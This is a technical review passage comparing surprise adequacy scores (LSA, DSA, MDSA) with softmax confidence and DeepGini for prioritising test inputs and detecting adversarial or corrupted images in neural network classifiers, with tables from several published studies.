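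Confidence always comes from the end of the network, whereas a tester can compute surprise at any layer, and the choice of layer makes a big difference. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella list this sensitivity to layer choice among the known weaknesses of surprise scores, citing a network in the original 2018 results whose best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99 while another gave 0.82. Kim and colleagues systematically compared layers at detecting adversarial examples and found that the deepest layer was the best in only 17 of 57 cases. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers often beat the final one. On house numbers, combining the distances from several layers raised their AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984, but they had to learn each layer's weight from validation examples.

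Different layers can also react to different unusual features of an input. Kim and colleagues computed surprise at an early convolutional layer of a network that steers a car. Some road images got high LSA and MDSA values although they were barely distorted. Their distinguishing feature was a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. If someone instead used the output probabilities as the trace, surprise could contain no information about the new input beyond what is in those probabilities.

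Even with the layer fixed, the scores depend on which trained copy of the network is used. Training starts from random weights, so a second run produces a network with different traces, though often about the same accuracy. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella found that surprise scores can be highly sensitive to this randomness.

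## The original experiments with surprise scores

Before 2018, testers mostly measured how thoroughly a test set exercised a network by counting the neurons it activated. Kim and colleagues objected that such counts give little information about any single input. One finer criterion divides each neuron's range of training activations into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. A single input reaches at most one section per neuron, so nearly every input scores 1/k, and a tester can't tell which of two inputs is more useful. The count also doesn't show how far an activation falls outside the training range.

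Their alternative is surprise. They expect networks to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and they treat an input as unfamiliar when its trace is far from the training traces, so a tester should expect errors on such inputs. *MetaSel* gives the same reason for using LSA, and still includes LSA, DSA and MDSA among its comparison methods.

This argument links activations to unfamiliarity, and unfamiliarity to errors. Testing the two links separately requires a measure of unfamiliarity that doesn't come from the activations. In a 2023 footnote, Kim and colleagues concede that surprise values have no ground truth, so they judge a score by how useful it is. They test whether high surprise is associated with errors and with deliberate alteration of the input, but neither test isolates unfamiliarity.

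### Accuracy on inputs ordered by surprise

For the accuracy experiment, Kim and colleagues sorted a standard test set by surprise. They started with the least surprising images and gradually added more surprising ones, recording the network's accuracy on the growing set. They then repeated this starting with the most surprising images, and drew a reference line by adding images in random order and averaging over 20 repetitions. All three lines end at the network's overall accuracy because the full sets contain every image. If the network makes more errors on more surprising images, the first line starts high and falls, and the second starts low and rises.

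Kim and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018. In 2023 they repeated the experiment with more image datasets and with MDSA, using the networks and layers listed below. The error counts are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Test images | Accuracy | Errors | Activation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36% | 64 of 10,000 | 3 |
| SVHN | 92.51% | about 1,950 of 26,032 | 4 |
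| CIFAR-10 | 81.88% | 1,812 of 10,000 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.54% | 4,946 of 10,000 | 43 |
| ImageNet | 76.28% | 11,860 of 50,000 | 93 |

Kim and colleagues reported that images with higher surprise were harder to classify correctly in every collection. This is decent evidence of a real relationship, since the collections ranged from ten classes to a thousand and the networks' accuracy from 50% to 99%. However, the MNIST result rests on only 64 errors. They also published the results as curves, without a summary figure such as APFD, so readers can't put a number on how good the ordering is or compare it with another score.

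The more serious gap is that none of the experiments, which cover four research questions in the 2018 paper and eight in the 2023 article, compares surprise with softmax confidence. This is a little odd, because the 2023 article says that surprise can technically count as a form of uncertainty quantification. It also describes two established uncertainty methods but doesn't test surprise against them.

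Without that baseline, unfamiliarity and low confidence explain a falling accuracy curve equally well. Suppose a network has low confidence on 200 of 1,000 test images and gets 40% of those wrong, but only 5% of the other 800. Suppose also that surprise is unrelated to errors among images with the same confidence, but that 160 of the 200 low-confidence images are in the more surprising half of the test set.

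| | More surprising half | Less surprising half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence images | 160, with 64 errors | 40, with 16 errors |
| Other images | 340, with 17 errors | 460, with 23 errors |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 92.2% |

In this example, accuracy is clearly lower in the surprising half, even though surprise gives no information about errors beyond what confidence already gives. A network that fails because the images are unfamiliar could produce the same two percentages. Kim and colleagues therefore showed that surprise predicts errors, but they did not show why.

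The original experiments also tested a network that steers a car, using real road scenes that a test generator had shifted, rotated, blurred or otherwise transformed. Images with higher surprise tended to be harder to make out. The network outputs a steering angle and has no class probabilities, so low confidence in the usual sense can't be the whole explanation. However, the check relied on people looking at a few images and didn't measure the network's steering errors, so it supports a link between surprise and strange-looking inputs more than a link between surprise and mistakes.

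### Agreement among LSA, DSA and MDSA

If LSA, DSA and MDSA measure the same property, they should rank inputs in a similar order. Kim and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Network | LSA and DSA | LSA and MDSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
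| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 (steering) | – | 0.73 | – |
| Chauffeur (steering) | – | 0.88 | – |

The average is 0.72. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it is the fastest to compute. LSA and MDSA look fairly interchangeable, as expected, since both describe how the training traces are spread out as a whole. DSA, which depends on two individual neighbours, agrees with them on three of the image collections but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

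The CIFAR-10 result also weakens the accuracy experiment as evidence about what surprise is. LSA and DSA, computed from the same layer of the same network, ranked the images in almost unrelated orders, yet accuracy fell as either score rose. At least two different properties of a trace must therefore correlate with errors on CIFAR-10, and we can't determine from a falling accuracy curve which of them should be called "surprise".

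### Detecting adversarial examples

Kim and colleagues' most impressive results in the 2018 paper are on adversarial examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues had already looked for such examples in the activations in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They applied a kernel density estimate to the last hidden layer, using the training traces of the predicted class. LSA is the negative logarithm of essentially the same quantity, except that a tester can compute it at any layer.

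Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to push an image out of its true class's region and towards the wrong class's region, but not all the way into it. They tracked a few MNIST digits through each step of an attack. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed.

Both studies used the same family of attacks:

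- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that increases the network's error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind. BIM-A stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, while BIM-B carries on for a fixed number of steps and ends up well past the decision boundary.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly changes the pair of pixels that most helps a chosen wrong class.
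- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) finds its very small changes by solving an optimization problem.

Kim and colleagues used each attack to alter all 10,000 test images in each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate altered from original images using only their surprise values. They trained it on 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images and tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each.

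On MNIST, the best layers gave an AUROC of 1.00 against FGSM and BIM-B, and at least 0.98 against the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the paper's introduction highlights DSA's 0.945 against C&W, but LSA scored higher against BIM-B, at 0.998. These are the best results among many layers. The best layer differs between attacks, so a tester who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose the best layer for it. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, for example, LSA had an AUROC of 0.93 at the first pooling layer and 0.59 at the deepest layer.

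A logistic regression with a single input variable can only keep the ranking by that variable or reverse it. It reverses the ranking if the altered images in its training sample have the lower average surprise. This probably explains an odd result from 2023. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.34 for LSA against C&W on the last hidden layer of the MNIST network with the default filter, which keeps 120 of the 128 neurons. The AUROC is 0.64 with a stricter filter that keeps 111 neurons, and 0.69 with no filter. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.34 into 0.66, so LSA may have ordered the digits similarly in all three cases, with the regression's direction differing only for the default filter. A good AUROC from such a detector therefore doesn't by itself show that the altered images were the more surprising ones. For most attacks, however, the plots of the raw values in the 2018 paper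 do show this.

Even a near-perfect result here is little evidence that a score can find ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2018 paper was 82.27% accurate, so it misclassified about 18% of the original images in the comparison. If a score ranked every error above every correctly classified image, but ranked altered images above ordinary errors only half the time, its AUROC would be 0.82 plus half of 0.18, or about 0.91. DSA's AUROC was higher, at 0.945, which is possible only if it ranked altered images above ordinary errors at least 69% of the time. For LSA against BIM-B, the same calculation gives at least 98%. Altering an image must therefore change its activations in a way that most ordinary errors don't share, and a score that detects this change may still miss the ordinary errors.

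### Density and uncertainty under attack

Kim and colleagues didn't compare their adversarial detector with softmax confidence either, but Feinman and colleagues had included a related comparison. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and used the variance of the outputs as a measure of the network's uncertainty. This variance isn't the same as one minus softmax confidence, but both describe uncertainty in the network's prediction.

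They recorded how often attacking an image raised the uncertainty and how often it lowered the density. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, next to the AUROC that Kim and colleagues found at the deepest layer of their CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | LSA (AUROC) | DSA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIM-A | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
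| BIM-B | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| C&W | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The density and LSA columns differ a lot for some attacks, even though the two formulas are closely related. One reason is that Feinman and colleagues compared each altered image with its own original, whereas an AUROC compares it with all the original images, which vary widely. The networks and attack strengths may also have differed.

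BIM-B almost always made the network less uncertain, and it almost always moved the trace into a sparser region. A score that only repeated the network's uncertainty would have rated most of these images less surprising than ordinary ones, but LSA separated the two groups almost perfectly. So activation density can carry information that the network's uncertainty doesn't, at least for images that an attack has pushed far past the boundary.

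The two versions of BIM also count against the idea that LSA measures closeness to the boundary. LSA barely distinguished BIM-A images, which stop just past the boundary, from ordinary images, but it flagged nearly all BIM-B images, which are much further from the boundary. This may be partly because BIM-B changes the image more, by an average of more than four times as much as BIM-A in Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. But JSMA and C&W made even larger changes, and LSA did much worse against them in the 2018 study, so the size of the change probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The difference is much smaller on MNIST, where LSA's AUROC at the deepest layer was 0.82 for BIM-A and 0.87 for BIM-B.

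Feinman and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on density and uncertainty together. It detected altered images better than either measure alone, with an overall AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. Their test was harder than Kim and colleagues' in one respect, because the comparison group included images with random noise of about the same size as the adversarial change. A detector therefore couldn't succeed just by responding to any change in the pixels. Kim and colleagues used only untouched images for comparison, so their results don't separate adversarial change from other kinds of disturbance.

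Detection results on standard attacks do not carry over to inputs that an attacker designs with the detector in mind.

### Repeating the MNIST experiment on 100 networks

By January 2021, Google Scholar listed 105 citations of the 2018 paper. Weiss and colleagues reviewed them and found 15 that used surprise in an experiment. Four of these treated it as a substitute for missing ground truth and judged other testing methods partly by how well they agreed with it. This is risky if nobody has established what the scores measure.

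Weiss and colleagues also repeated part of the original work. They trained 100 networks with the same architecture on MNIST and tested whether LSA and DSA could tell ordinary test digits from digits modified by FGSM and from digits with realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast or extra marks. Their AUROC results over the 100 networks were as follows.

| Modified digits | Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
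|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | LSA | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

This confirms the original finding that surprise detects adversarial digits, using a different network and a faster version of Kim and colleagues' code. It also extends the finding to corrupted digits, though both scores detect these less well. It doesn't reproduce the accuracy experiment, because Weiss and colleagues ignored whether the network classified a digit correctly. All the results come from MNIST, which they acknowledge is small and clean.

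The measured variation seems mild given the warning that surprise can be highly sensitive to the randomness of training. DSA hardly varied, and even for LSA the standard deviation was at most 0.014. The largest spread, 0.081 for LSA on FGSM digits, may also overstate the score's instability. FGSM builds its images from the network's own gradients, so each network would normally face different altered digits. The spread was less than half as large on the corrupted digits, which don't depend on the network.

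Still, the spread is big enough to matter when comparing two methods on a single network. In the two studies by Kim and colleagues, the AUROC for LSA against C&W at the sixth activation layer of a CIFAR-10 network was 0.60 in 2018 and 0.50 in 2023. The networks had the same architecture and their accuracies were within half a percentage point, though the detectors' training samples also differed in size. Small differences between layers in either study could easily come from chance.

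An AUROC also doesn't measure how stable an individual image's score is. If the AUROC changes by 0.037, at least 3.7% of the pairs of an ordinary and a corrupted digit must have changed order. The true share could be much larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Two networks might have the same AUROC even if different digits get the highest surprise scores. Checking this would require correlating the scores of the same images across networks, and Weiss and colleagues don't report those correlations.

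The choice of reference traces can also change the scores, even within one trained network. A tenth of the training data usually gives nearly the same ranking as all of it, but on CIFAR-100 Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.64 between the two rankings for MDSA, and LSA failed altogether. This is likely because a tenth of CIFAR-100 leaves about 50 images per class, too few to estimate how 64 activations vary together. With 30% of the data, the correlations for MDSA and LSA were both at least 0.95. When Weiss and colleagues left out the most surprising training digits to protect DSA from noisy examples, detection was slightly worse than when they left out digits at random, so noisy examples don't seem to be much of a problem for DSA on MNIST.

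Kim and colleagues define surprise through a network's response to an input, so different inputs can legitimately get high scores when the network is retrained. Softmax confidence changes with retraining too. The surprise score's instability matters when someone treats the score as a property of the image, for example by calling a digit "rare" or "unlike the training data". All 100 networks were trained on the same digits, so a corrupted digit's relation to the training data stayed the same and any change in its rank must come from the networks. A high score from one network therefore shows that the digit is unusual for that network, and only agreement across several would suggest that it is unusual relative to the training data.

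Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. This would reduce the random part of the score, but the tester has to train several networks, and the average no longer describes the one network that will be deployed.

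## Comparisons with softmax confidence at finding misclassified inputs

The original surprise experiments had no confidence baseline, so they couldn't show whether a tester gains anything by computing surprise. Other researchers have since computed both scores on the same networks and test inputs and compared how early each one finds the mistakes. Confidence usually does better, but its lead varies a lot, partly because researchers measured success in different ways.

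### The first comparisons

In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a later extension of it. All four networks were at least 97.7% accurate on held-out MNIST digits, but their accuracy on EMNIST ranged from 72.9% to 95.7%. Byun and colleagues ranked the EMNIST inputs by softmax entropy, by DSA, and by dropout uncertainty, which they measured as the entropy of the average output over many dropout runs.

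Success was measured by plotting the number of errors found against the number of inputs checked, and expressing the area under this curve as a percentage of the area for a perfect ordering. A random ordering scores about 51 for the most accurate of the four networks and about 58 for the least accurate, because a perfect ordering has less of an advantage when errors are common.

| Accuracy on EMNIST | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 runs | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
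|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
| 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

Entropy and last-layer DSA are within 0.6 points of each other on every network, with DSA slightly ahead on the least accurate one. Each row describes a single trained network, so these small differences could easily be due to chance. The choice of layers may also partly explain why the scores are so close. Byun and colleagues used only the last one or two layers because earlier ones had too many activations for their hardware, and activations so close to the output are likely to have the most in common with the output probabilities.

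Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison in the same year. They trained three small networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format as MNIST) and two larger ones on CIFAR-10, for a total of eight pairs of network and dataset. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation between each score and whether the network misclassified each test image. They write in the abstract that uncertainty is three times stronger than surprise at identifying errors, but in the results section they write "up to 3 times". The table shows their correlations for ordinary test images, with a calculated ceiling in the last column.

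| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | DSA | LSA | Ceiling without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 98.51% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.05% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| WLeNet, MNIST | 99.57% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 89.99% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
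| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 92.88% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 91.99% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.77% | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The ceiling matters because Kendall's correlation compares images in pairs, and a pair can raise the correlation only if the network classified one image correctly and the other incorrectly. An accurate network produces few such pairs. If its error rate is e and no two images have the same score, even a perfect ranking has a tau-b of only √(2e(1 − e)). Tau-b is the usual version of Kendall's correlation and the one that fits the published values. DSA's correlation of 0.16 for the first network is close to the maximum of 0.17 and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97.

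Confidence's tau-b correlation exceeds the ceiling on all three MNIST networks, which is possible only if many images have exactly the same confidence. They probably do, because computers round probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. Tau-b adjusts for ties by dividing by a smaller number, so ties among the easy images raise the correlation even if errors come no earlier in the list.

The claim of "3 times" seems to come from the same effect. The largest ratio of a leading uncertainty score's correlation to DSA's is 3.1, for the WLeNet network on MNIST. That uncertainty score uses dropout and measures how evenly 50 runs of the network spread their predictions over the classes. DSA's correlation there is within 3% of the ceiling and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, so no score could rank the errors three times as well. The dropout score's correlation reaches 0.28, presumably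 because all 50 runs agree on most digits, which leaves those digits tied.

The ceiling is less of a problem on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the correlation for confidence is 1.06 to 1.37 times that for DSA, though ties may inflate these ratios too. Confidence still has the higher correlation on all eight pairs, so the study supports a modest lead over DSA and a much larger one over LSA, which Ma and colleagues computed on the deepest hidden layer.

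Feng and colleagues' original evaluation of DeepGini also favoured the output probabilities. DeepGini located errors earlier than neuron coverage and surprise, but they ordered inputs by surprise coverage rather than raw surprise scores. Weiss and Tonella point out that Feng and colleagues also measured APFD only on MNIST and didn't test DeepGini against entropy, which they had rejected because its formula was less simple. The result is therefore little evidence of whether DeepGini improves on plain softmax confidence, or of how well surprise works when testers use it directly.

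### Adversarial test sets

A good classifier makes few mistakes on a standard test set, so Feng and colleagues added adversarial examples to get more misclassified inputs. Weiss and Tonella object that this gives softmax scores an unfair advantage, because an attack works directly on the output probabilities these scores are computed from and usually stops as soon as the prediction changes.

Suppose an attack on a three-class network stops as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability, leaving the output (0.48, 0.45, 0.07). DeepGini is then 1 − (0.48² + 0.45² + 0.07²) = 0.56. The maximum for three classes is 0.67, so this image goes near the top of the list. If the attack continues until the output is (0.99, 0.01, 0), DeepGini is 0.02 and the image goes near the bottom. Whether DeepGini detects the error therefore depends on when the attack stops, even though the network is wrong both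 times.

The experiments with adversarial images fit this account. Ma and colleagues added images from five attacks to their test sets, one attack at a time, and errors became easier to detect with every uncertainty or surprise score they tested. The correlation with misclassification ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for confidence and from 0.47 to 0.70 for DSA. Confidence had the higher correlation in all 40 combinations of attack, network and dataset. Ma and colleagues concluded that adversarial images are not a challenging test for these scores, and suggested that the scores may be better at separating altered images from real ones than at separating errors from correct predictions.

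Ma and colleagues also kept the intermediate images that two of the attacks produced before causing an error, most of which the network still classified correctly. Confidence outperformed DSA on these images in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions came from the Carlini and Wagner attack on the LeNet networks, where the differences were small (0.58 against 0.59 on MNIST, for example).

Softmax scores fail on other mixtures of attacks. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which proposes a new way of ordering test inputs, includes test sets that are half ordinary and half attacked images. Each attacked image was made with one of five attacks chosen at random, two of which can push an image well past the decision boundary. DeepGini's APFD fell from 83.7% on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images to 51.6% on the mixed set, from 77.2% to 49.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 88.7% to 50.3% on SVHN. A random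 ordering has an APFD of about 50%. DeepGini probably did this badly because some attacks left the network uncertain and others left it nearly certain, which put attacked images at both ends of the list.

DeepGini still performed well on the mixed set in only one of the four image collections, ImageNet-100, where its APFD was 84.3%. An APFD that high is possible only if the network misclassified at most 31% of the inputs. Half of the inputs had been attacked, so many of the attacks must have failed.

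Weiss and Tonella avoided the problem by using corrupted inputs instead of adversarial ones. Noise, blur and typing errors don't depend on the network under test, so they have no built-in tendency to leave the output probabilities nearly tied. Corrupted inputs are also closer to what a deployed system receives.

DeepGini's APFD on MNIST had been above 98% with adversarial images, but it was 87.8% with corrupted ones. Weiss and Tonella call this a drop of more than 10%, which slightly overstates it because Feng and colleagues reported rescaled APFD. On that scale, the 87.8% becomes about 90%. The different code probably didn't cause the drop, since the orderings by surprise coverage scored about 65% on ordinary MNIST digits in both studies.

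### Weiss and Tonella's replication

Weiss and Tonella's study is the most thorough comparison of how well surprise and confidence find misclassified inputs. It covers 39 ways of ordering test inputs: DeepGini, 4 other uncertainty scores, 10 methods based on surprise and 24 based on neuron coverage. Weiss and Tonella wrote their experiment scripts without consulting the original DeepGini code, so that they wouldn't copy its mistakes.

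The experiments used three image tasks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and one text task, in which a transformer network classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each task had a nominal (uncorrupted) test set and a second set that added an equal number of corrupted inputs. The corruptions for Fashion-MNIST's clothing images included noise, blur, brightness changes and flipping. Those for reviews imitated wrong autocompletions, wrong autocorrections, poor word-by-word translations and typing errors.

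Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks per task and averaged the results, so the outcome is unlikely to depend on one unusually good network. For LSA and MDSA they used only the training traces of the predicted class, as is usual. The table gives the average APFD in per cent when inputs are ordered by raw score.

| Test set | DSA | LSA, per class | MDSA, per class | Softmax confidence | DeepGini |
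|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nominal | 92.48 | 87.47 | 89.86 | 98.22 | 98.22 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 69.73 | 65.13 | 68.64 | 88.09 | 87.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, nominal | 76.71 | 60.99 | 64.34 | 86.42 | 86.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 71.48 | 64.26 | 64.29 | 72.26 | 72.36 |
| CIFAR-10, nominal | 61.17 | 49.77 | 56.13 | 70.81 | 70.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 57.93 | 47.28 | 52.98 | 68.79 | 68.90 |
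| IMDB, nominal | 66.20 | 55.83 | 65.78 | 73.52 | 73.52 |
| IMDB, corrupted | 65.18 | 56.14 | 64.14 | 68.93 | 68.93 |

Softmax confidence beats all three surprise scores on all eight test sets. On nominal MNIST, where the difference may look small, the average error is at about position 180 in a list of 10,000 digits ranked by confidence and about position 750 in a list ranked by DSA. A tester working down the DSA list would have to label far more digits to find the same mistakes.

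DSA is the best of the surprise scores on every test set, and LSA is the worst. On CIFAR-10, LSA is no better than chance at ranking misclassified inputs above correct ones, and slightly worse than chance when the test set includes corrupted images. Kim and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as LSA rose. Their network was more accurate (82%, against about 69% here), and surprise also depends heavily on the layer used to compute it. LSA is not reliable enough for a tester to assume that a relationship found on one network will hold on another.

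Raw APFD depends on the error rate, so the next table converts the confidence and DSA figures to AUROC. The conversion is approximate because it uses error rates from the inputs that Weiss and Tonella held out in their retraining experiments, which aren't exactly the inputs used to measure APFD.

| Test set | Error rate | Confidence (AUROC) | DSA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nominal | 0.9% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
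| MNIST, corrupted | 6.3% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, nominal | 9.9% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 27.8% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, nominal | 30.8% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 35.3% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| IMDB, nominal | 16.3% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, corrupted | 19.7% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Some of the fall in APFD on corrupted data is an effect of the measure. On CIFAR-10, for example, confidence sorts the corrupted set almost as well as the nominal one. Confidence's lead over DSA on CIFAR-10 is also larger on this scale, at 0.14 on nominal images and 0.17 on corrupted ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that surprise suits networks that are not yet well trained, while uncertainty suits well-trained ones. The CIFAR-10 networks were the least accurate here, yet DSA did badly on them, so these results don't support that suggestion, at least for finding errors.

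The exception is corrupted Fashion-MNIST, where DSA nearly matches softmax confidence, almost entirely because softmax confidence got worse at finding misclassified inputs. Corruptions such as flipping may lead the network to make confident mistakes, which confidence scores miss, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

Weiss and Tonella tested the differences for statistical significance, with a strict correction for comparing 741 pairs of methods. The softmax scores beat surprise and neuron coverage with very low p-values and large effects, but didn't differ significantly from one another. DeepGini's success therefore doesn't depend on its formula, since one minus the top probability works just as well. Weiss and Tonella urge anyone who proposes a new method to compare it with this simplest baseline.

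Dropout uncertainty, which required 200 runs per input in the study's setup, was less consistent. It had the highest APFD of the uncertainty scores on corrupted MNIST (90.59%) and corrupted Fashion-MNIST (73.07%). On film reviews, its APFD was only 60.38% on the nominal set and 56.56% on the corrupted set, well below DSA's.

Surprise scores also take much longer to compute. Ordering an MNIST test set took one or two seconds with a softmax score, 60 seconds with MDSA, 152 seconds with LSA and more than 17 minutes with DSA. Since labelling is the main expense, the extra time wouldn't matter much if DSA found the errors earlier.

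### Ties on two-class tasks

Softmax confidence and DeepGini have identical results on the film reviews, and so do entropy and the top-two gap. This follows from the formulas. With two classes, the output is fully described by the larger probability p, since the other one must be 1 − p. The four scores are then:

- one minus the largest probability: 1 − p
- one minus the top-two gap: 2(1 − p)
- DeepGini: 2p(1 − p)
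- entropy: −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With two classes, each of these scores is highest at p = 0.5 and falls steadily as p rises to 1. They therefore rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same APFD, which depends only on that order. With three or more classes, the remaining probability can be spread in different ways, so the rankings can differ, as in the earlier example of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

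The tie means that the IMDB results provide one comparison between confidence and surprise, not four. It also means that a surprise score can't gain an advantage on a two-class task by recovering information about the runner-up class that the top probability leaves out. Dropout uncertainty is not part of the tie because it is calculated from many outputs per input.

### What the rankings don't identify

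These experiments establish which score puts errors nearer the top of the list. They don't establish what either score measures.

On the corrupted MNIST set, for example, DSA's AUROC for errors was 0.71, slightly below what a score could get by detecting corruption alone. Half of that set is ordinary digits, of which the networks misclassify about 0.9%. The error rate for the whole set is 6.3%, so the networks must misclassify about 12% of the corrupted digits. A score that ranked every corrupted digit above every ordinary one, but ordered the digits randomly within each group, would put most of the errors in the first half of the list and have an AUROC of about 0.73.

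DSA's lower AUROC could therefore arise because DSA responds to corruption whether or not the network classifies the input correctly. Such a score would be less useful for finding mistakes, but it would still measure something that confidence might not. DSA could equally be a noisy version of confidence, with no additional information. Adding enough random noise to the softmax scores would also lower their AUROC from 0.91 to 0.71.

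The results on nominal digits rule out the simplest form of the corruption account. That set contains no corrupted images, yet DSA has an AUROC of 0.93, so it must also respond to some property of ordinary digits that correlates with errors. That property might be low confidence, or unusual handwriting that the network tends to misclassify.

### Newer and larger networks

The most useful recent comparison comes from a 2026 study of neural collapse by Liu and colleagues, who tested LSA, DSA and several softmax scores as baselines on 14 pairs of network and dataset. The largest networks were ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, image classifiers with 152 and 201 layers, which they trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Like Byun and colleagues, they measured the area relative to a perfect ordering, both for the whole list and for the first 500 inputs. The table gives the results for some of the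 larger networks.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Confidence, whole list | DSA, whole list | LSA, whole list | Confidence, first 500 | DSA, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.787 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.708 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-152 | 54.8% | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
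| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 58.1% | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.839 | 0.883 | 0.834 |
| IMDB, transformer | 75.5% | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.522 | 0.511 |
| AG News, transformer | 90.3% | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.700 | 0.487 | 0.461 |

Across the 14 pairs, DSA and confidence perform almost equally well. DSA does better on 6 of them, and the largest difference in either direction is 0.03. LSA does worse than confidence on all 14. These results are much more favorable to DSA than Weiss and Tonella's. On CIFAR-10, for instance, confidence and DSA both have an AUROC of about 0.94 for the ResNet-18, whereas in the earlier study confidence had 0.80 and DSA 0.66.

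Long training may explain the agreement between DSA and confidence. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 300 passes through the data and their TinyImageNet networks for 500, and training of this kind leads to neural collapse. In that limit, DSA reflects a logit and a term common to all classes, so DSA and confidence should rank the test images similarly if the common term varies little. The choice of layer could also produce the agreement, but Liu and colleagues don't report which layer they used.

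For the first 500 inputs in the list, DSA does worse than confidence on 13 of the 14 pairs, by as much as 0.09 for the DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. The most surprising inputs may include odd images that the network still classifies correctly. Testers who can label only a few inputs will use just the top of the list, so this result matters more to them than the tie over the whole list.

Liu and colleagues also combined images from four attacks into adversarial test sets. Averaged over six networks, DSA scored 0.898 on the whole list, confidence scored 0.895 and LSA scored 0.886. Errors were so common in these sets that a random ordering scored 0.834, so the methods had little room to differ.

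The paper's own method did better than either confidence or DSA on nearly every pair. It adds the gap between the top two probabilities to a measure of how much an input's output probabilities changed over 30 saved stages of training. The improvement thus came from using more information about the output, not from comparing activation traces with those of the training data. The speed difference persists on large networks. On TinyImageNet with DenseNet-201, the surprise scores took 762 seconds and the softmax scores took 16.

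*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* extends the comparison to a vision transformer and to BERT, a language network. It reports that the surprise baselines scored close to the 50% expected of a random ordering on most test sets. This is weak evidence against raw surprise, because those baselines ordered inputs by surprise coverage. Some of the LSA results may also not reflect LSA. Ordinary and per-class LSA scored the same to three decimal places on all the SVHN and AG News test sets, although they use different reference traces. That would happen if the density estimate had failed and given every input the same score.

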